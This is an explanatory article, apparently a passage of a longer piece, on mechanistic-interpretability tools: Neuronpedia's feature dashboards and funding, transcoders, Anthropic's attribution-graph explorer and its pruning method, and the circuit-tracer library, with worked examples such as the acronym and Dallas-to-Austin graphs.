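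Because all the features are in one database, the site can offer tools that a static page can't. Visitors can search the labels by meaning, or enter a sentence and get the features that fire most strongly on it. They can test a feature on their own text, steer the model with it, or collect features in a list to share. Testing and steering need a running copy of the model. Lin could run GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, but even GPT-2 XL would have needed a graphics processor with a lot of memory.

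Since March 2024, other software has been able to request data from the site through an API, a set of addresses that return data instead of pages. When one researcher wanted to download all the labels for Bloom's features, Lin explained how to request a single feature, asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop, and offered to send the data directly.

Researchers supply the weights and whatever Neuronpedia's staff need to load them, and the staff provide the text, computing, labels and servers. In Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the staff sum up this division with the line "Researchers do research" and promise to do everything else. This process doesn't check whether the features are any good, so researchers and readers have to judge that themselves. Lin and Bloom said in 2024 that they would look into adding benchmarks for SAEs, and the site now hosts results from one, SAE Bench.

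### Transcoders on the same pages

Neuronpedia began hosting transcoders in 2024, before it had an interface for attribution graphs. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski had announced a transcoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. The site's staff put the layer 8 transcoder online unprompted and told the two researchers afterwards. It had about 22,000 dashboards, each with its own address and a box for testing new text. The first version had no histograms or automated labels, and the staff had spot-checked only the first few pages.

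Neuronpedia shows transcoder features in the same page layout as SAE features. A dashboard requires two things, how strongly a feature fires on each token and which direction it adds to the residual stream, and a transcoder provides both. Its decoder direction is already a residual-stream vector because the MLP's output goes straight into the stream, so the software can compute logit effects exactly as it does for an SAE on the residual stream. Neuronpedia's page for feature 653 in the layer 9 transcoder has a label from GPT-4o mini ("components related to technology and design specifications"), a list of suppressed tokens that begins with *onite* at −0.73, and the usual link for embedding the page in another website.

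Pages for residual-stream SAEs and transcoders support slightly different conclusions. An SAE page describes something present in the residual stream at one depth, whichever earlier layer put it there. A transcoder page describes one piece of a particular MLP's work, so the top texts show when the MLP does it and the logit effects show what it adds to the stream. This is more useful for tracing a computation, provided the transcoder imitates the MLP well, but none of the standard panels measures how well it does.

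*Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper for Google DeepMind's first large SAE release, mainly covers SAEs for the Gemma 2 models but includes one suite of transcoders for the 2B model. The team trained these transcoders almost exactly as it trained its MLP SAEs, but they performed worse. *Gemma Scope* suggests several explanations. Transcoders may not scale as well to larger models or to newer designs such as Gemma's gated MLPs, and JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders. There could also be a mistake in the team's transcoder code, or in the SAE code behind Dunefsky and colleagues' more favorable comparison. Comparing an SAE dashboard with a transcoder dashboard would not reveal any of this.

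Neuronpedia relaunched with just over 600,000 dashboards, all for GPT-2 small. For Gemma Scope, its staff planned 40 million, with automated labels. They had made about 20% of these when they asked for a separate grant on Manifund to pay for the computing (*Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*).

### Who pays for the site

Decode Research, the organization that runs Neuronpedia, also maintains SAEDashboard and SAELens, a library for training SAEs. Grants and donations fund Decode Research. Lin's first funding was $2,500 from Austin Chen of Manifund in July 2023, for work Lin had already finished. Chen estimated the market price of that work at $10,000 to $20,000. Bloom received a separate $25,000 the same month, according to *Regranting in 2026*, and the two began to collaborate only later.

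By February 2024 Lin had spent his grants and was paying for the site himself. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. He wrote that he worked more than 70 hours a week and did all the coding, design and support. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and similar problems, then funded the site for a year.

Neuronpedia's homepage in November 2026 lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund), Anthropic and Manifund among the site's supporters. In 2025 Lin also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, backed the grant for the Gemma Scope dashboards and a later one. In his comments on the later grant, in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research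 projects*, he praises Lin's engineering but regrets that Curt Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had decided to leave. He hoped that David Chanin, who now develops SAELens, would fill the gap. Anthropic and Nanda's team both have releases on the site, so some of its support comes from people who use it.

### Opening the code and data in March 2025

Neuronpedia had few staff, so every new collaboration drew on the same engineers' time. For example, to host AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for steering methods, the staff had to add a new kind of object called a "concept", which visitors can explore and search as an alternative to SAE features. Lin writes that collaborations like this didn't scale well, because they required his team's engineering time and long exchanges with the researchers to check that everything was right.

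On March 31, 2025, he therefore published the site's code and data. *Decode*, a fundraising page for the organization, lists the license for both as MIT, which allows almost any reuse. Outside researchers could now write the technical part of a new tool and leave the interface and scaling to his staff. The data took up over 4 terabytes, covered 11 models, and included more than 60 million features and similar units and more than 50 million labels. If the staff had finished the Gemma Scope plan by then, Gemma Scope accounted for about two thirds of the features.

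A group can also run its own public or private copy of the site, with its own model and features, and export its dashboards for others to load into their copies. Lin's team put most other changes on hold for two months to get the code ready.

Lin wrote that his team would still do most of the work on collaborations in the near term, and that the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented or organized for anyone else to use. After the release, groups with their own engineers no longer had to wait for Lin's team, but the release was much less useful to researchers who had come to Neuronpedia because they had no engineers.

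### Gemma Scope 2 and the figures for late 2026

McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025. Forty days later, the weights were final but some dashboards and labels were still missing. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) expected the work to be done by February 14, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, an issue of the site's newsletter. The collection covers over 64 million features, more than the whole site held in March 2025, in ten Gemma 3 models (base and chat versions of five sizes). A single transcoder, for layer 26 of the 4B chat model, has about 262,000 features, nearly as many as all 12 of Bloom's SAEs combined.

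Transcoders had previously been an extra, but McDougall and colleagues trained them for every layer of every model size. Neuronpedia presents each one as a source, as it does with SAEs. Its page for their layer 26 transcoder gives the path to the weights, whereas the page for Dunefsky and Chlenski's layer 8 transcoder has no configuration.

The new transcoders do have one part that a feature page can't show. They are skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output:

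$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first term is the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature has a dashboard. The second term doesn't belong to any feature, so no dashboard shows what the MLP does through it, even if every feature has a perfect label.

Google DeepMind's release also includes crosscoders and CLTs, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Chanin and colleagues mention dashboards only for SAEs and transcoders. A CLT feature could still have an ordinary address under the layer it reads from. A crosscoder feature reads from several layers, so it doesn't fit naturally into an address scheme with one layer per source.

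The site's own figures give a rough idea of its growth:

| Date | Features | Models | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunch, 2024 | over 600,000 | 1 | not stated |
| March 2025 | over 60 million | 11 | over 4 TB |
| November 2026 | 50 million in the search | 43 | over 5 TB |

The number of models almost quadrupled between the last two dates, counting base and chat versions separately, while the data grew by only about a quarter. The figure of 50 million can't be a full count, since Gemma Scope 2 alone has more features than that. It may be out of date, or the search may leave some features out.

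Neuronpedia's homepage lists 37 releases. Five are Chanin's, but most come from outside Decode, including from OpenAI, Alibaba, Apollo Research, the open research group EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. In November 2026 the staff again added neurons, 8.6 million of them, with 1.3 million community explanations. The number of models is nine according to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, and ten according to the documentation.

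## Anthropic's attribution-graph explorer of March 2025

On March 27, 2025, four days before Lin published Neuronpedia's code, Anthropic released its own interface alongside two papers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, explains how to build attribution graphs and tests the method mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Both papers come with interactive graphs that readers can open in a browser.

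A dashboard describes one feature, but the explorer has to show hundreds of features for one prompt and the connections between them. It also has to include enough of each feature's dashboard for readers to work out what the feature represents.

### Nodes, edges and what stays frozen

To build a graph for a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a CLT. At each token and layer, they correct the CLT's output by adding the difference between it and the MLP's real output. Each correction is an error node in the graph.

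The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens. A feature that fires on three tokens has three nodes. The software adds the most likely output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Ameisen and colleagues usually needed fewer than three. Edges lead out of token nodes and error nodes but never into them.

In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, about 88 features are active per token on average. An eight-token prompt therefore produces roughly 700 feature nodes.

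Even with the MLPs gone, two nonlinear operations lie between one feature and the next: attention, and normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the attention patterns and the divisors, and freeze them at those values. After that, every direct route from one feature to another consists only of additions and of multiplications by fixed numbers. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t*, and the total input *h* that the target receives, are

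$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation and *w* is the virtual weight, the combined strength of all direct routes from the source to the target. It is "virtual" because no single weight in the model has this value. A route can run through the residual stream at one token or through attention from an earlier token to a later one. Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, *w* includes all of its decoder directions that write before the target's layer.

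The total *h* is called the pre-activation, because the target's nonlinear function has not yet acted on it. Here is an example with four inputs, leaving out the bias:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Token | | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.1 |
| Pre-activation | | | 1.0 |

Feature 2 is twice as active as feature 1, but it lowers the target's input.

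The edges add up exactly, but whether the target fires also depends on its threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the target fires with an activation of 1.0. Without the token's edge, it would receive 0.7 and still fire. Without feature 1, it would receive 0 and stay off. The size of an edge is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of removing it.

The software finds all the edges into a node with a single backward pass, which works back through the model from that node. The computation needed for a graph therefore grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and compute only the inputs of the nodes that seem most influential so far.

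### How pruning works

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all routes and remove the nodes with the least influence.

The software first converts each node's incoming edges into shares by dividing each edge's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values. In the example above, the absolute values add up to 1.8, so feature 1 has a share of 1.0/1.8, or 56%, and feature 2 has 22%. To score a longer route, the software multiplies the shares along it. If the target node has a 40% share of the input to an output node, feature 1's influence along this route is 0.56 × 0.40, or about 22%.

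If *N* is the matrix of all these shares, *N*² covers the routes with two edges, *N*³ the routes with three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other node is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output nodes, giving more weight to likelier output tokens, and keeps the top of the list until it has covered about 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of about 98%. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

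With these settings, a typical graph keeps about a tenth of its nodes and one in 500 of its edges, and explains 20% less of the model's behavior. The measure of "behavior explained" is a completeness score. It is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from tokens and features, with errors and everything the software has pruned counted as unexplained. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", different thresholds gave these results:

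| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 more than quadruples the number of nodes a reader has to deal with. This graph is small, but Ameisen and colleagues write that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

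Because the method uses absolute values, it keeps nodes that make the output less likely as well as nodes that make it more likely. It can also overrate two inputs that cancel each other out, because it counts each one as influential.

### The acronym graph, one node at a time

The main example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The group doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorized its acronym, but it completes the text with "DAG" at a probability of 0.992. (The tokenizer writes capitals as a special token followed by lowercase letters, so the graph's output node reads "dag".)

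Hanna and colleagues, whose library uses the same interface, describe four panes. The main pane shows the whole graph, with each feature placed at the token where it is active and error nodes drawn as diamonds. The other three show the selected node's connections, the selected feature's dashboard, and a smaller graph that the reader builds. Hovering over a node shows information about it. Clicking a node selects it, turns it pink, and fills the connections and dashboard panes.

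In the published graph, a reader can select a feature that Ameisen and colleagues labeled *say "_DA_"*. It is active on the last token of the prompt, "N". The strongest inputs in its list are these, in Ameisen and colleagues' own labels:

| Input | Layer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| digital | 1 | +0.098 |
| analyses | 1 | +0.083 |
| Error node at "N" | 12 | +0.071 |
| Unlabeled feature in the "Analytics" group | 1 | +0.065 |
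| analytics | 1 | +0.056 |
| Unlabeled feature in the "say D_" group | 11 | +0.054 |

The absolute values of the 35 listed inputs add up to almost exactly 1, so the interface appears to show each edge as a share of the node's total input rather than in the formula's raw units.

The strongest single input is a feature for "digital", but this is misleading because several features have the same role. The four features in the "Analytics" group add up to 25% of the input, the three in the "Digital" group to 16%, and three features for saying a word that starts with D to 11%. So the feature mostly combines two words from the prompt, one beginning with D and the other with A. Another 14% of its input, ignoring signs, comes from error nodes, which have no explanation.

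The list of outputs shows which nodes the combined "DA" affects next. The strongest edge, +0.118, leads to a feature in layer 17 that also promotes D and mostly DA. Two edges have a weight of +0.042, one leading to a "say dag" feature in layer 16 and the other directly to the output "dag". A reader can click on any of these to continue along the path.

Ctrl-clicking or Cmd-clicking a node pins it to the reader's own smaller graph. Holding "g" while clicking pinned nodes merges them into a supernode. The finished graph for this prompt has eleven labeled boxes and an output. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "say DAG". Other boxes represent being inside an acronym and the N that is already there. "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that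 it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

Grouping is useful because the features are often more specific than the explanation needs. Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization, but on this prompt it only matters that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem on the output side. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to group nodes automatically, for example by clustering the decoder directions, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

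Ameisen and colleagues released the code for the interface under an MIT license. The interface is a simplified version of the tool Anthropic's researchers use internally, which has a rearrangeable grid of panels. The released code displays precomputed graphs. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for computing the graphs and a version of the interface on Neuronpedia.

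### The feature panel and the five conventions

Most of the older dashboard is still there in the explorer's feature panel, though some parts of it have changed in meaning.

| Convention | In the explorer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted top activations | Present, with stronger activations in deeper orange | Nothing |
| Range samples | Present, in nine intervals | Nothing, but they matter more |
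| Logit effects | Present | A feature has several decoder directions |
| Short label | Present, mostly written by hand | It can depend on the prompt |
| Permanent address | A feature number, such as F#05477227 | The papers link to graphs |

The top activations for *say "_DA_"* contain acronyms such as SEDA (Standby Equity Distribution Agreement), ERDA and JPDA. The texts come from several public collections, including web documents and chatbot conversations, which partly addresses the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found, that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the collection. The middle intervals still contain acronyms with DA, such as HDA and PLDA. The samples with activations closest to zero include Rangda, a character in a temple dance, and a badly scanned auction notice, so the label "_DA_" fits the strong activations better than the weakest ones.

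Weak activations matter more in a graph than on an ordinary dashboard, because the prompt determines how strongly a feature fires. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the name. Someone reading only its top activations would probably label it "synergy" and leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it was active on the name and seemed to play the same role as the other features in the group. Unlike a dashboard label, which describes a feature in general, a supernode's label therefore describes what its features do on one prompt.

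Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. When they studied how Haiku adds two numbers, they first used a feature's text examples to label it "the sum ends in 5", but it turned out to detect one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

Logit effects changed the most, because a CLT feature has a decoder direction for each layer that it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues describe the panel as showing the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses through its direct connections to the output. For a connection between two features, they add up all the decoder directions that write between them before computing the dot product. Every layer comes before the output, so the same rule would give

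$$\text{logit effects of } s = \Big(\sum_{\ell \ge \ell_s} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

where *d* is the feature's decoder direction for layer ℓ, and the sum runs from the feature's own layer to the last one. Suppose a feature writes to three layers, and its directions change a token's score by 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The panel would then show 0.2. A panel based only on the first direction would show 0.4, and neither number would reveal that the third direction works against the other two.

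The sum also covers more of a feature's influence than the old panel did, because a CLT feature can write directly to the late layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that the resulting lists are still usually more meaningful for features in later layers.

### Weights for all prompts, edges for one

A feature's logit effects are the same for every prompt, but an edge in the graph also depends on the feature's activation and on the frozen attention patterns, so it applies to only one prompt.

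A feature's dashboard can suggest a quite different role from the one it plays in a particular graph. The tokens that *say "_DA_"* promotes most are *ada*, *da*, *adas*, *oda* and *eda*, and *dag* is only tenth, so a reader of the dashboard alone would have little reason to connect the feature with DAG. On the acronym prompt, the feature is important because it has direct edges to "dag" and to a feature for saying "dag".

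The fixed connections between features, the part of the virtual weight that doesn't go through attention, also hold for every prompt, so listing the strongest ones on every dashboard would be convenient. But when Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the most strongly connected features had no clear relation to games.

They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some connection, even if they never fire on the same text. To see how common this is, they compared the fixed connections of 1,000 features with how often the connected features fired together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that never fired together. These weights probably have no effect on what the model does, although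 a larger sample of text might include cases where they do.

To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

*V<sub>ij</sub>* is the fixed weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, the *a*'s are their activations, and 𝔼 is the average over a large collection of text. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It is zero if the two features never fire together, however large the weight is. For the game feature, this weighting removed many of the unrelated connections.

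If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so the filter removes an important connection. It also leaves out effects that travel through attention. A graph for one prompt avoids much of the interference because it contains only features that are active on that prompt, but the reader has to start again with each new prompt.

### How long a graph takes to read, and how often it helps

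Reading a graph takes much longer than reading a dashboard. In its announcement of the two papers, Anthropic estimates "a few hours of human effort" per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Much of that time goes into opening feature panels, writing labels and deciding which nodes belong together. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface is fairly complex and takes some time to learn, so they present their main results as simplified diagrams that readers can follow without it.

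Studying a graph for hours often yields little. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is hard to quantify, and "satisfying" is their own judgment. The published examples are successes, and even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A newcomer who starts with the published graphs will probably expect too much from a new one.

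The choice of transcoder also affects how much a user has to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for one analogy prompt, the average path from a token to the output was 2.3 edges long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced them all to features in the first layer. This leaves fewer nodes to label, but the shorter path isn't necessarily the one the model takes.

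### What a reader can miss on the screen

The Copenhagen example shows how a tidy graph can hide part of the computation. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way too, the CLT graph gives the right output by a different mechanism.

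Better training wouldn't rule this out, because even a CLT that reproduced every MLP output perfectly on its training texts could have learned a function that differs from the MLPs' on other kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses about the model, and Neuronpedia has since described them the same way.

Error nodes are at least visible. Since they have no inputs and no dashboard, a path that reaches one ends there. How much this matters depends on the prompt. On the acronym prompt, error nodes supplied about 14% of the input to *say "_DA_"*, and the rest was still readable. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The CLT's training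 data probably included few texts like it. A graph for unusual text may therefore fail in just the cases that safety researchers care about.

Missing attention is easier to overlook because the graph can still look complete. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", so a reader can see that the model copied the name. The model probably attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this because it takes the attention pattern as given.

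The same problem is worse for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph for its correct answer, "B", shows little more than the letter B being copied from the prompt, and doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this. In July 2025 Anthropic extended the method to attention.

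A graph also shows only active features, although a model's behavior can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features, so a researcher who doesn't already suspect such a mechanism has no reason to look for it. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", on which they were active.

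### Testing a graph by changing the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym graph in the original model. They suppressed one supernode at a time by setting each of its features to the negative of that feature's original value. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for saying its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph.

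Suppressing the "say _A" supernode in this way had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. That supernode contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they often needed large negative values because zero wasn't enough. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest continues to work unless they overcompensate.

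Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is also automatic. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they compute the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold those outputs and the attention patterns fixed, and run the rest of the model. A direct edge from feature A to feature B is then nearly certain to pass the test, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. The real test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts. Even for this test, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

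Anthropic's researchers also ran broader checks that didn't depend on chosen examples. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A feature's total influence on the output, along all routes, also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. These results support using influence to decide which nodes to prune. They are weaker evidence that individual paths are accurate, since some of the correlation probably comes from direct effects that were almost bound to agree with the graph.

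Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement that the graph describes, then compared the results. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that both models' activations changed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. A short stretch of a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a chain that runs through most of the model.

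For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Their graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. They chose their labels and supernodes before running any experiments on the prompt. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku's output became "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the model uses the state to find the capital, but it doesn't show that every intermediate step in the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

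## Circuit Tracer on Neuronpedia

The interface code that Anthropic released in March 2025 could display attribution graphs but not compute them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program, wrote circuit-tracer, a library that computes them, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic released the library on May 29, 2025, together with a hosted version that Decode Research had built on Neuronpedia.

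An earlier open library could find circuits of features, but users had to assemble a dataset of prompts and choose a measure of the model's performance. They also couldn't click through the features or label them. Hanna and colleagues wanted people with little programming experience or computing power to be able to trace circuits. Their library works from a single prompt, and people can use the hosted version with only a browser.

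### From a prompt to a graph file

A visitor to Neuronpedia clicks "New Graph", picks a model and a source set, and types a prompt, such as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". At launch the only model was Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with the transcoders from the first Gemma Scope release. The source set for these transcoders is called gemmascope-transcoder-16k, where "16k" refers to the roughly 16,000 features in each layer.

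On the server, circuit-tracer loads the model and its transcoders as one object. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. It then runs the prompt, selects the output tokens to explain, and computes the direct effects between nodes as Ameisen and colleagues did. Longer prompts activate more features, and the table of effects between them grows with the square of their number, so by default the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes.

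Next, the library prunes the graph, by default with the same thresholds as Anthropic (80% for nodes and 98% for edges), and writes the result to a JSON file. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the whole process takes a few seconds.

The file has four parts: general information about the graph, a list of nodes, a list of edges, and the saved state of the reader's smaller graph. Each node can include its influence score from the pruning step, so a reader can hide more nodes in the browser without recomputing the graph. Hanna and colleagues link to their Dallas graph with the node threshold lowered to 60%.

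### How a node finds its dashboard

The graph file contains the information that the browser needs to find top activations and logit effects, but not the data itself. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the exact rules and includes a schema, a formal list of the file's required and optional fields.

One node in the Dallas graph stands for feature 5943 in layer 21, which is active on the prompt's last token, "is". Under the schema's rules, these fields identify it:

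| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| scan | gemma-2-2b | The model |
| neuronpedia_source_set | gemmascope-transcoder-16k | The collection of features |
| feature | 17793573 | The layer and the feature's number, combined |
| ctx_idx | 10 | The token's position in the prompt |

The third value comes from the Cantor pairing function, which turns any two whole numbers into one and never gives the same result for two different pairs. For layer *L* and feature number *i*, it is

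$$\text{feature} = \frac{(L+i)(L+i+1)}{2} + i$$

*L* + *i* is 5,964, so the result is 5,964 × 5,965 / 2 + 5,943, or 17,793,573. To reverse this, the site finds the largest number of the form *n*(*n* + 1)/2 that is not above 17,793,573, which is 17,787,630, with *n* = 5,964. The remainder, 5,943, is the feature's number, and 5,964 − 5,943 gives layer 21.

The site now has the three parts of an ordinary dashboard address: *gemma-2-2b*, *21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k* and *5943*. Neuronpedia gave SAE features the same kind of address, and the page works without a graph. The address doesn't include the token's position, so a feature that fires on two tokens has two nodes but only one dashboard.

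An uploader who forgets the pairing step may not notice, because the schema only requires the field to be an integer or empty. The schema's sample node, which represents feature 253 in layer 0, has an unpaired 253 in this field. That works for someone who keeps dashboard files with those numbers on a private server. In a file that points to a Neuronpedia source set, the correct value is 32,384. There, 253 would mean feature 0 of layer 22, and the reader would see a normal-looking dashboard for the wrong feature.

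A second schema covers the dashboard files that uploaders host themselves, and it requires less than a Neuronpedia page contains. Each file must have the feature's number and a list of text examples, grouped by activation range, with a value for every token. The promoted and suppressed tokens are optional. The schema doesn't set a minimum number of ranges, so a file with only top activations would be valid. It has no field for a histogram, a firing rate or a label. Labels are attached to nodes in the graph file instead, which suits an interface where a label may describe what a feature does on one prompt.

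### Uploading graphs from other libraries

Researchers can also upload graphs computed with other software. The model must have an entry on Neuronpedia under the name given in the *scan* field, and uploaders can create one through the API. They then paste the file into a validator on the site, which lists errors, missing fields and optional fields they could add. Finally, they upload the file through a notebook or the API.

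The uploader can then supply dashboards by naming a source set on Neuronpedia, including one they have added themselves, or by giving the address of a server that holds the files and lets other websites load them. Both fields are optional in the schema, so a graph can be valid without any dashboards. Readers of such a graph have to rely on the uploader's labels.

Lin's early examples include a graph for GPT-2 small from the interpretability company Goodfire and one for a four-layer model from EleutherAI, which wrote a separate library called Attribute. Neuronpedia also displays Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which visitors can't compute themselves because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

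The schema is based on Anthropic's file format. It specifies the form of a graph but does not require a record of how the graph was made. Each edge has a source, a target and a number, and the fields for the software and its settings are optional. Two groups could compute their edges differently and still produce valid files that look alike on screen, so it would be risky to compare edge strengths across libraries without checking the methods first.

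The common format has also helped people who don't need the interface. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael Kenney, a researcher from the physical sciences. The tool loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and looks for small wiring patterns that recur, a technique from systems biology.

### The Dallas graph

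Lindsey and colleagues had already traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, which also answers "Austin". The link to their graph records 26 pinned nodes, 19 of which they sorted into five supernodes:

| Supernode | Active on | Nodes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
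| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |

The other seven nodes are the prompt tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", the output, and three features outside any group. One of these three is feature 15589 in layer 20, which fires on "is". The same feature also fires on "Dallas", where it belongs to the Texas group.

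The Texas group matters most here because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. Six features that Hanna and colleagues connect with Texas are active on "Dallas". The features for saying a capital city are active on the next token, "is", where the model predicts the answer.

A feature can have a broader label on its dashboard than in the graph. Neuronpedia labels feature 5943 in layer 21 "cities", while Hanna and colleagues put it in the group for saying a *capital* city, which fits its role on this prompt.

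Hanna and colleagues computed the version of this graph in their paper with a CLT of 2.5 million features. The public graph they link to uses the Gemma Scope transcoders, one per layer. Texas features appear in both graphs, so they probably don't come from a quirk of one dictionary.

### Testing the graph by steering

In August 2025, Neuronpedia added steering to the graph page. A reader pins some nodes, clicks "Steer", and sets how strongly to raise or lower each node or supernode. Lin (2025) tried this on the Dallas graph in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. He hypothesized that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then applies "capital" to get Austin.

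| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

The two suppression results are more convincing together than either is alone, because each intervention changed one part of the answer and left the other in place. With the Texas features suppressed, the model still named a capital, but it was New York's. Suppressing the "capital" features left an answer that was still about Texas but was no longer its capital. If the steering had caused only general damage, the answers would probably have been less orderly.

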